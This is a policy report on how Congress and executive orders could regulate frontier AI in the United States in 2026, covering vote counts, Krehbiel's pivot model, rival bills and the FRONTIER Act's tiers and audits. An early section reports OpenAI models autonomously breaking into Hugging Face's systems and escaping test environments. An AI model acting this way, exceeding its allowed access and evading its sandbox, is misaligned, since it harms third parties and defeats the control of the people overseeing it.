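# Congress, executive orders and the regulation of frontier AI

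## Two routes to a federal rule on frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train them with very large amounts of computing power and sell them as systems that write software, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. The U.S. federal government can make rules for these companies in two ways. Congress can pass a statute, or the president can sign an executive order, which is a written directive to the executive branch. Statutes and executive orders differ greatly in what they can require of a private company and in how easily a later government can undo them.

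### What counts as a frontier model

The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, uses "frontier" for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It accepts that this is a moving benchmark. A model can drop out of the category without changing, because better ones appear. The think tank considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders, and says that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

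A moving benchmark is awkward for law, since a company has to be able to tell whether a rule applies to it. One possible fixed threshold is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, considers it a workable proxy but wants definitions that follow capabilities and change with them. The draft Great American AI Act would instead define large frontier developers by revenue of more than $500 million, according to *AI Regulation in Development?*, a survey of pending rules by the law firm Haug Partners. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses a model's ability in cyber operations. A "frontier developer" is therefore a company that trains frontier models and meets the size or capability test in the relevant law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a CSIS comparison of state and foreign rules, found that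 American states and other countries still disagree on such definitions, and warned that details of this kind have often held up legislation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Much of the pressure for rules in 2026 comes from a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out its own steps, had broken into its systems. The agent got in with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software, then gained wider privileges and moved through the internal network. It took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

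Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. In August OpenAI published a technical report on the breach. The company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

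An unreleased model took part in the attack, so a law that applied only once a company put a model on the market would have applied too late to protect Hugging Face. Existing criminal law does not obviously cover the case either. Breaking into a computer is a federal offence, but it depends on what a person intended, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

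Members of both parties responded with bills, and the sponsors of at least one, the Stop Rogue AI Act, cited the incident. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

### How a statute comes about

A member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill, which goes to the committee responsible for its subject. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing on it and whether to call a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills get no further than the committee. A simple majority can pass a bill in the House, but in the Senate supporters usually need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate before they can vote on the bill. Both chambers have to pass the same text. The president then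 signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Each stage or office at which someone can stop a bill is called a veto point.

When a bill is signed into law, the process of regulating is only about halfway done. Congress seldom writes technical detail into a statute. Instead it delegates, giving an agency the power to make detailed binding rules. The agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, considers them and publishes a final version, which companies can challenge in court. Somebody then has to enforce the rule by checking what companies do and penalising those that break it.

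The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the summer of 2026, illustrates how much has to happen after a bill is signed. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, it would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could seek civil or criminal penalties for noncompliance. On the day of signature there would be no under secretary and no licensed assessor. Before assessments could begin, the president would have to fill the post, and the new office would have to hire staff and decide what makes an assessor competent.

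Some drafters write that delay into the bill. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, under which most measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the draft the strongest of the current proposals and the wait its biggest problem. If the bill became law on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027, most of its duties would start in July 2028.

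### How an executive order comes about

White House staff draft an executive order, the agencies that will carry it out comment on the draft, and government lawyers check that the president has the power to give its instructions. There is no hearing or vote, and outsiders learn what a draft contains only if somebody shares it. After the president signs the order, the Federal Register (the government's official journal) prints it and the agencies start work, usually against deadlines in the order.

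Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of powerful models, shows how quickly the executive route can move. Officials had worked on the order for weeks. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, confirmed that the final text cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He welcomed the change because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. A similar change to a bill would normally have needed an amendment and a vote in committee. Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it on 5 June as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 30 or 60 days to complete their tasks.

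The agencies finished the main task, a framework for reviewing models, by the deadline of 1 August. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. An agency making binding rules under a statute would ordinarily have to publish a draft and respond to comments on it. That takes longer, but it gives engineers outside government a chance to find mistakes.

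An executive order cannot create new powers. Agencies carry it out with the authority that earlier statutes gave them and the money that Congress has already approved, and Trump's order includes both limits. An order binds a private company only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president or an agency the power to do so. It stays in force until a president revokes it, a court blocks it or Congress passes a law that overrides it.

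### Six tests of an effective rule

Whether a rule on frontier AI is effective, by either route, depends on six things.

- Legal force over developers: a company has to obey whether or not it agrees. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, obliges developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and report incidents, as Center Forward (2026) describes.
- Speed: little time passes between the decision to act and a working system. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design a review framework, against the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would apply.
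- Technical fit: the rule catches the models and the conduct that cause the danger, and not much else. A line at $500 million in revenue would miss a dangerous model from a company that earns less.
- Enforcement: somebody can detect a breach and make it costly. Under the FRONTIER Act a company that defied the government could face civil or criminal penalties.
- Durability: the rule outlasts a change of president or of majority. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety on 30 October 2023 and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, dates that appear in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
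- Ease of revision: the government can update the rule as models change without starting again. Under Executive Order 14409 the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to qualify for review, and can move that threshold without a new order.

Legal force and enforcement do not always go together. A statute may require every developer to test for dangerous capabilities without providing anyone who has the skill and access to judge the quality of the tests. A government that buys a company's products, or can make trouble for it in other ways, may also get the company to comply with a request that has no legal force.

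It is harder to make a rule both durable and easy to revise. The veto points that make a statute hard to repeal also make its outdated clauses hard to amend. A president can quickly amend an executive order, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. The usual compromise is delegation, in which Congress sets a lasting duty and leaves the numbers to an agency that can change them. How well this works for AI depends on how much authority Congress is willing to delegate and on whether the agency has people who understand the models.

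### The position on 4 December 2026

No federal statute sets general safety duties for frontier developers. *Regulating AI* (Harris, 2025), a report from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises members of Congress, states in its summary that Congress has enacted no law establishing broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI. Recent Congresses have mostly passed narrower provisions, according to the same summary, which the blog post *From CRS* (2026) reprinted in April.

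Nothing since April appears to have changed that. By mid-September members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Agreement was harder to reach, with Trump opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On 4 December AP still found no consensus on which core ideas might reach a final law. Members had not settled whether a federal law should displace state ones, or even whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI.

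The federal measures in place are voluntary, at least on paper. One is the review under Executive Order 14409. The other is an accord that the heads of six companies signed with Trump in September. Its signatories have now agreed to hire an outside auditor for model safety by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The review may be less voluntary in practice. Conner calls it a de facto licensing system. Hashim and colleagues similarly argue that the MONITOR Act, a new bill from Senator Adam Schiff that would forbid the release of an advanced model without government approval, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, the review has more force over developers than its text gives it, but a company contesting a decision would have no published standard to cite.

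Republicans control both chambers of Congress until January 2027, when Democrats take over under a Republican president. Until then, the outgoing Congress continues to legislate in a lame-duck session. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions that it may still pass export limits on AI chips, and treats safety rules for frontier models as a matter for the next Congress.

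A bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The current Congress, the 119th, ends at noon on 3 January 2027. A sponsor who wants to continue with a lapsed bill has to reintroduce it in the 120th Congress, where it gets a new number and goes back to committee, and earlier hearings and votes have no formal effect. The FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, will lapse unless Congress passes it in the next four weeks.

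Its text can be reintroduced, with or without changes. Trahan has been reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described them. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, so it cannot lapse in January. Its sponsors and Schiff probably published their texts this late with the next Congress in mind. Executive Order 14409 does not expire with this Congress, so the voluntary review will still be running at noon on 3 January. Congress will then have no frontier AI bill before it until a member introduces one.

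## How many votes a frontier AI law needs

When Democrats reintroduce a frontier AI bill in January, they will be able to pass it through the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, they will be four votes short of ending debate. If President Trump vetoes the bill, they will need many more Republican votes in both chambers to override him.

A recount in Minnesota on 3 December brought the Democrats to 260 House seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Two Louisiana seats are still undecided, and Republicans are favoured in both runoffs on 12 December. No party has won a House majority this large since the 1990 elections (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). The Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who caucus with them.

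| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate (cloture) | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These figures assume that every member votes and that no Democrat defects. Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* says an override needs the votes of 31 House Republicans, but that figure predates the Minnesota recount. An override takes two-thirds of those voting, so absences lower the number of votes needed. If 16 Republican senators stayed away, the 56 Democrats could override a veto by themselves. Cloture takes 60 votes however many senators turn up.

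### Krehbiel's model of the pivotal member

The arithmetic shows how many Republicans are needed, but not which ones or what they could demand in return. The usual tool for working that out is a model by Stanford political scientist Keith Krehbiel. In *Pivotal Politics*, he argues that the decisive vote on a bill is usually the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority.

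The model represents policies as points on a line. For frontier AI, 0 is a complete ban on developing frontier AI models and 100 is no federal duties at all. The president and each member of Congress have a preferred point, and members offered two policies vote for the one nearer to theirs. Current law, called the status quo, is also a point on the line.

Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a course at MIT, sets out the order of moves:

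1. The median member, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side, proposes a bill or accepts the status quo.
2. The filibuster pivot, whose vote completes the three-fifths majority, decides whether debate ends.
3. The president signs or vetoes the bill.
4. After a veto, Congress can override with two-thirds, so the member who completes that majority decides.

If the 100 senators are ranked from the strictest regulator to the most permissive, a bill that tightens the rules needs the vote of the 60th. If that senator prefers the bill to the status quo, the 59 stricter ones do too. To survive a veto, the bill needs the 67th senator and the 290th member of the House, ranked the same way. A bill that loosens the rules needs 60 votes from the permissive end, so the 41st senator is the pivot.

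Suppose that Trump would veto any new duty on developers, and that the 67th senator's preferred point is 80. If the status quo is 100, that senator will accept any bill between 60 and 100, because it is closer to 80 than the status quo is. A median member who would like a bill at 40 has to settle for about 60. Suppose instead that the status quo is 75. Every stricter bill is farther from 80 than the existing law is, so the 67th senator votes against all of them and the law doesn't change. In general, if the override pivot is at *v* and the status quo is at a higher point *q*, the strictest bill that can survive a veto is at 2*v* − *q*. If *q* is no higher than *v*, no stricter bill can survive.

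The gridlock interval runs along the line from the 41st senator to the 67th. No bill can change a status quo that lies inside it. If the president is willing to sign a stricter bill, the interval ends at the 60th senator instead.

In Magazinnik's family leave example, existing law lay between the median member and the override pivot on the president's side, so the president would veto a change and gridlock resulted. An economic stimulus package could pass because existing policy lay outside the gridlock interval.

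The positions of 80 and 75 are invented, but the reasoning applies to AI. There is no general federal statute on frontier developers, so the status quo is near the permissive end, where, in the model, the biggest changes can pass. It is not quite at 100, because the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, the September accord and state laws such as California's SB 53 all put some pressure on developers. A senator who thinks these are adequate has less reason to vote for a federal statute. A weak first statute could also make a stronger second one harder to pass, by moving the law to a point the pivotal senator accepts.

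In *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, Krehbiel (1996) traces gridlock to supermajority rules and finds that it occurs whether or not one party holds both Congress and the presidency. When Congress does break gridlock, the winning side tends to be large and bipartisan.

Magazinnik lists several things the model leaves out, including parties, interest groups, local spending projects and the possibility that members disagree about more than one issue at once. The model also assumes that the median member can get a bill to the floor, but in practice committee chairs and party leaders control which bills reach it.

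### What the election did to the pivots

According to Mesa's *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, Democrats flipped nine Republican-held Senate seats. This does not mean the 60th or 67th senator will be any keener on regulation than before.

This count assumes, for simplicity, that every Democrat favours stricter rules than every Republican, and it ranks senators from strictest to least strict. Democrats now have 47 seats, so the 67th senator, whose vote is needed to override a veto, is the 20th Republican. In January it will be the 11th. If the nine Republicans who lost their seats were all among the first 19, the 67th senator will be the same person as today. If they were all among the first 12, the 60th will also be the same person. The 67th changes only if Democrats replaced a Republican ranked 20th or later, which is possible, since Lee reports gains in strongly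 Republican states. The median will shift, because the 50th and 51st senators are Republicans now and will be Democrats. The senators writing the bill will therefore want stricter rules than the senators whose votes they need.

A simple majority will at least be easier to keep together. Democratic leaders could lose five votes in the Senate and 42 in the House and still pass a bill that needs only a simple majority.

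Going from four Republican senators to 11 may also be easier than it appears. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution and George Washington University, told Stevenson that a bill written to attract four Republicans might have to move so far from the Democrats' starting position that it would attract a dozen or more. Few senators are left in the ideological centre, so there is no small group of moderates to win over one by one. The Niskanen Center's *Unified or divided government* quotes a similar remark that members "tend to go in groups". A dozen Republicans would be enough to override a veto in the Senate, but the concessions might lose the bill some votes on the left, and it would need another Republican for every Democrat it lost.

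### Ways around the 60 votes

Democrats could change the filibuster rule themselves. Through a procedure known as the nuclear option, a simple majority of senators can set a new precedent for how the Senate applies its rules. Democrats used it in 2013 to end the 60-vote requirement for most presidential nominees, and Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominees in 2017.

The requirement still applied to ordinary bills on 4 December 2026. Chuck Schumer, who had led a failed attempt to weaken it in 2022, was re-elected as the Democrats' Senate leader on 1 December. He beat Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to abolish the filibuster, by 38 votes to 12, according to The New Republic's *The Bar for Chuck Schumer Was Just Raised*. Schumer has promised that Democratic senators will discuss the filibuster soon, but he has not said what he wants. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene,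 2026) describes them as divided. Some think the rule blocks useful laws, while others value the debate it encourages and the power it gives a minority.

Abolishing the filibuster would help a frontier AI bill only if Trump were willing to sign it, in which case 51 votes would be enough. If he vetoed the bill, it would need 67 votes in the Senate with or without the filibuster. Binder doubts that Democrats will abolish the filibuster, partly for this reason and partly because a later Republican majority could then pass its own bills with 51 votes. That majority could also repeal an AI law with 51 votes, so Democrats might pass a law a little sooner, but it would be less likely to last.

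Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending bills, already avoids the filibuster. Schumer said after his re-election that Democrats would use it where Republicans would not cooperate, according to Shutt and Figueroa's *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*. The procedure strictly limits what a bill can contain. Senator Elizabeth Warren has distinguished bills that suit it from non-budget ones, such as a ban on stock trading by federal officials, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era, the veto and the filibuster* (2026).

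Most frontier AI rules look much more like the stock-trading ban. A duty to test a model, report an incident or keep a way to shut a system down is neither a tax nor a spending measure. Democrats could probably use reconciliation to tax data centres, or to give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models. Extra money would let CAISI run more tests but would not require companies to submit their models. The president can veto a reconciliation bill like any other, which is why Binder expects reconciliation to be "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool" in the next two years.

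The Congressional Review Act of 1996 is even less useful here. It lets Congress overturn recent agency rules by simple majority, again subject to a veto, but Congress cannot use it to create a duty. It also does not apply directly to presidential actions such as Executive Order 14409.

Nominations are different because the Senate majority can confirm or block nominees without anyone else's agreement. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Stevenson that the Senate might consider almost none of Trump's nominees over the next two years. Democrats could offer to confirm some of them in return for Trump's signature on a bill, but it is unclear whether they would use that leverage for AI.

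### How often Congress finds the votes

*Polarized We Govern?* (Binder 2014) measures gridlock as the share of important issues that Congress leaves unresolved. Binder identified these issues from unsigned *New York Times* editorials, so that the list would not depend on what Congress chose to take up. An issue counted as important if the paper ran at least four editorials on it during a two-year Congress. She then checked news coverage and congressional documents to see whether Congress and the president had acted on it.

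Binder's figures run from 1947 to 2012, and gridlock increases over the period. In 2011–12 Congress left 71% of salient issues unresolved, about the same as in 1999–2000, its other postwar low point. (Brookings' *Polarized We Govern?*, a web summary of the paper, gives 75%.) Binder thinks 71% is probably too low, because she had to count as successes a highway bill that lasted two years instead of the traditional six and a deficit deal that depended on a committee which later failed.

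The Congress of 2001–02 did much better, leaving 34% of its 35 salient issues unresolved. Eight of those issues arose from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress acted on all eight. Without them, the unresolved share would have been about 44%. A national emergency can evidently break gridlock, at least on matters directly connected with it. The Hugging Face breach, a far smaller shock, has had no such effect so far.

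Other political scientists study the laws that Congress did pass. Curry and Lee, in *Non-Party Government*, examined the votes on all laws enacted from 1973 to 2016, and separately on the landmark ones. The coalitions behind both sets of laws were nearly as bipartisan at the end of the period as in the 1970s. According to the Niskanen Center, a majority of each party in the House votes for roughly 90% of laws.

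The Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship* extends the count to 2022. Majorities of both parties supported more than 80% of the laws enacted since 2012. For important laws, of which a typical Congress passes about 12, the share was 64%, and 90% of them had votes from at least a tenth of the minority party. These figures make the Senate look more partisan than it is, because they cover only recorded votes and the Senate passes many bills by voice vote or unanimous consent.

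Curry and Lee also identified 254 policy priorities that majority parties had set over about 30 years. According to the University of Maryland, the majority party clearly succeeded on only 10 of them (4%) without support from the minority party and its leaders.

The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to, because Binder's gridlock score counts bills that die in committee, while Curry and Lee's measure covers only enacted laws. A Congress that passed three laws unanimously and ignored 30 problems would look bipartisan on their measure and gridlocked on hers.

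Researchers still disagree about how bad the gridlock is. The Miller Center calls the gridlock narrative "exaggerated", because recent Congresses have enacted as many pages of law as those of the 1970s and 1980s. Page counts are weak evidence against gridlock, as they do not show whether Congress dealt with the matters that most needed a law. Binder's list is also flawed, because it reflects the interests of one newspaper's editorial board.

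The researchers also disagree about causes. In Krehbiel's model, party membership makes no difference. David Mayhew, whose work started much of this research, found that Congress passed about as many landmark laws under divided government as under unified government. Binder found that unified control helps Congress legislate, and that polarised parties and differences between the House and the Senate hinder it. On her account, a Democratic Congress and a Republican president in a polarised period, as is due in January, are a poor combination for legislation. None of the three would expect Democrats to enact a frontier AI law by themselves.

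### The rival bills

Each party is divided over AI, which makes a bipartisan majority more likely but makes it harder to predict what that majority would support. The table compares five proposals, using descriptions from Crowell & Moring and WLRN.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Stage | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent), Rep. Greg Casar (D) | Introduced September 2026 | Bans superintelligence; pauses advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists |
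| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu (D), Rep. Nathaniel Moran (R) | Introduced July 2026 | Companies must be able to shut down their systems; the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown in certain catastrophic incidents |
| Warner framework | Sen. Mark Warner (D) | Published July 2026 | NIST-led testing of models; ban on software meant to bypass safety controls |
| Cantwell framework | Sen. Maria Cantwell (D) | Policy framework | Prompt reporting of serious safety and security incidents |
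| Revived Thune–Klobuchar bill | Sens. John Thune (R), Amy Klobuchar (D), Ted Cruz (R) | Under revision in September 2026 | Companies legally responsible for mitigating harms from their models, according to reported drafts |

Warner's testing proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is separate from the House discussion draft of the same name. The description of the Thune–Klobuchar bill is the least certain entry because it comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Politico. Thune and Klobuchar introduced the original version in November 2023.

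Democrats' positions range widely, from a ban to a reporting duty. Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, wants to prohibit superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. Warner wants testing, but he also wants to give verified AI agents access to the major online platforms, which would help the industry sell agents.

Republicans are also divided. Senator Josh Hawley has joined Chris Murphy, a Democrat, on a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Since the election, House members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Moran is one of its three co-chairs, and it has more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues.

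Three Republican senators, Hawley, Thune and Cruz, have worked on bills that would hold AI companies responsible for harm, though the three have not backed the same text. Cloture would take four Republicans, one more than this group. Thune's support could bring more than his own vote, because he led the Republican majority in the outgoing Senate and his backing would make it easier for colleagues to follow. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republicans, eight more than these three.

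The single line in Krehbiel's model fits these proposals only roughly. A ban on superintelligence belongs near 0 and a reporting duty much closer to 100, but it is less clear where to put liability. A conservative senator may dislike giving an agency power over companies and still be happy to let injured parties sue them. When there are several separate questions, sponsors can trade concessions on one for votes on another and build majorities that a single line would rule out. Opponents can also use a side issue to split a majority, and an obvious candidate is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

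The present Senate has found a large majority on a related subject. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that includes protection for electricity customers against the costs of data centres. Seventy-three votes would be enough in the Senate to override a veto. But the vote only moved the bill to its amendment stage, and electricity costs are a more familiar complaint than the behaviour of frontier models.

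### Trump's veto and the pressure of voters and money

Trump rejected regulation in September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. He wrote that strong regulation would drive the companies into bankruptcy, and called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". If he still holds that position when a bill reaches him, its sponsors will need the votes of 11 Republican senators and 30 Republican representatives to override a veto. If they can persuade him to sign, they will need only four Republican senators.

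The president may be open to a bargain. Shutt and Figueroa report that in November he predicted he would veto what Democrats sent him for a month or so, then name his terms. The September accord leaves room for later regulation, according to AP. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March, which includes child protection and electricity costs. Daniels also expects that Democrats would find it hard to do this and still satisfy their own voters.

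Overriding a Trump veto is less far-fetched than it would have been a year ago. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stevenson that override coalitions no longer looked inconceivable, especially for proposals that return authority from the president to Congress. But many frontier AI bills would give the executive branch more authority. The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, for example, would give new emergency powers to cabinet secretaries who answer to Trump, so some Democrats may hesitate too.

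Public opinion favours action, but the evidence that it decided votes in November is weak. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring, and voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. But the poll combined AI with data centres, so a person worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one worried about losing control of AI. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* attributes the result mainly to prices, the war with Iran and concern about corruption. CBS News reports that the votes planned for the Democrats' first 100 days concern Medicaid and health insurance tax credits.

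National polls are an imperfect guide to the pivotal members. The 60th and 67th senators will probably be Republicans, who answer to voters in their own states and in many cases will worry more about a primary challenger than about a Democrat. Only polls of Republican voters in those states would show whether concern about AI puts these senators at risk. The majority in the AP-NORC poll who found AI development too fast must include many Republicans, but it is not clear how many of them would vote against a senator over it.

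The effect of money is even harder to judge. Irreplaceable, a group that wants to halt all frontier AI development, launched a seven-figure campaign in the first week of December, according to AP. That is a small sum to spread across Congress, and the campaign came too late for the midterms. Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress in early December, although its immediate problem was chip exports. Krehbiel's model doesn't include lobbying, which could change the outcome by shifting a pivotal senator's preferred policy.

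Business support for moderate rules may persuade Republicans more than a campaign for a halt would. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government authority to stop the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. A Republican senator could vote for these measures and tell constituents that business leaders had asked for them.

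## The path of the FRONTIER Act through committees

The FRONTIER Act went to committee in the House in July and has yet to reach the House floor. Most of the delay comes from the House's own procedures, and the bill has not got far enough for the Senate's 60-vote rule to matter. It grew out of a draft that the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* calls the most serious bipartisan attempt so far at comprehensive AI legislation.

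### One draft, many bills

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text that members publish for comment before they introduce a bill. They wanted to hear from experts and the public first, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Four other members, two from each party, joined them. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which is responsible for much technology legislation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte also has a graduate degree in AI.

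The 269-page draft had four titles, covering frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. It included provisions as specific as scholarships and the liquid cooling of computers. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that Trahan had already met resistance over the draft's three-year block on state laws about AI development. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

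The draft's breadth also caused a procedural problem. A House bill can go to every committee responsible for some part of it, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that this one would have gone to as many as eight. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it by subject, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

Published accounts conflict on when the bill was introduced and how many bills the House Science Committee approved in July. Crowell & Moring date the introduction to June, when only the draft existed. The tracking service LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives 23 July, as does the sponsors' announcement, Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The number of bills is harder to settle. Saxena reports that 11 cleared the committee, but also that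 the draft's authors split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The safest reading is that the Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, whatever their number.

Splitting the draft let the easier parts advance, but members who wanted the scholarships no longer had to vote for safety duties for developers to get them. Obernolte hoped to recombine the parts for a single floor vote in December.

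### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. A company is in the lowest tier if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Whether it moves to a higher tier depends on its revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates. Companies in the higher tiers have all the duties of the tiers below.

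| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | A public report on each new model at release; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | A published safety framework; a yearly audit; registration; regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

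The June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), determined which companies its safety provisions covered by revenue, without considering spending. Companies that earned $50 million or less in a year had no duties under those provisions, so a start-up that had spent $2 billion on training and sold nothing would have been exempt. Under the FRONTIER Act, that start-up would have to report incidents but would not need a framework or an audit, because the large tier requires revenue as well as spending. The new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

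### Frameworks, audits and assessments

A large developer would have a year from enactment to publish and implement a safety framework. The framework would have to explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the model from theft and responds to incidents. The under secretary would set minimum requirements within 180 days, without which a company could comply by writing and following an undemanding plan.

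Every year the company would hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed the framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the company could not make the auditor's pay depend on the result.

Very large developers would face a more thorough review by an independent verification organisation, licensed by the under secretary, which would report at least every six months. The organisation would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a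 model's escape from control. Each verifier would propose its own methods for weighing benefits against risk when it applied for a licence, so two verifiers could reach different conclusions about similar models.

Verifiers would have some reason to be candid about problems they find. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to apply. The June draft had no such exception. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The main risk for a careless verifier would therefore be losing its licence.

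A bad assessment would not by itself stop a model or lead to a fine. The developer would have to give the verifier a written response within 14 days and send the government a report within 30. The bill penalises a company that withholds access or fails to file, but it sets no penalty for having inadequate precautions. The under secretary's rules could fill this gap, because they must cover when corrective action is mandatory.

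The start date for assessments is also uncertain. The June draft gave companies one year from enactment. Under the bill, the year starts only when the under secretary licenses a verifier with room for a client. If the under secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and issued a licence immediately afterwards, a company could wait until about 18 months after enactment to hire a verifier. If no qualified organisation applied, the duty would never begin.

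### Incident reports and penalties

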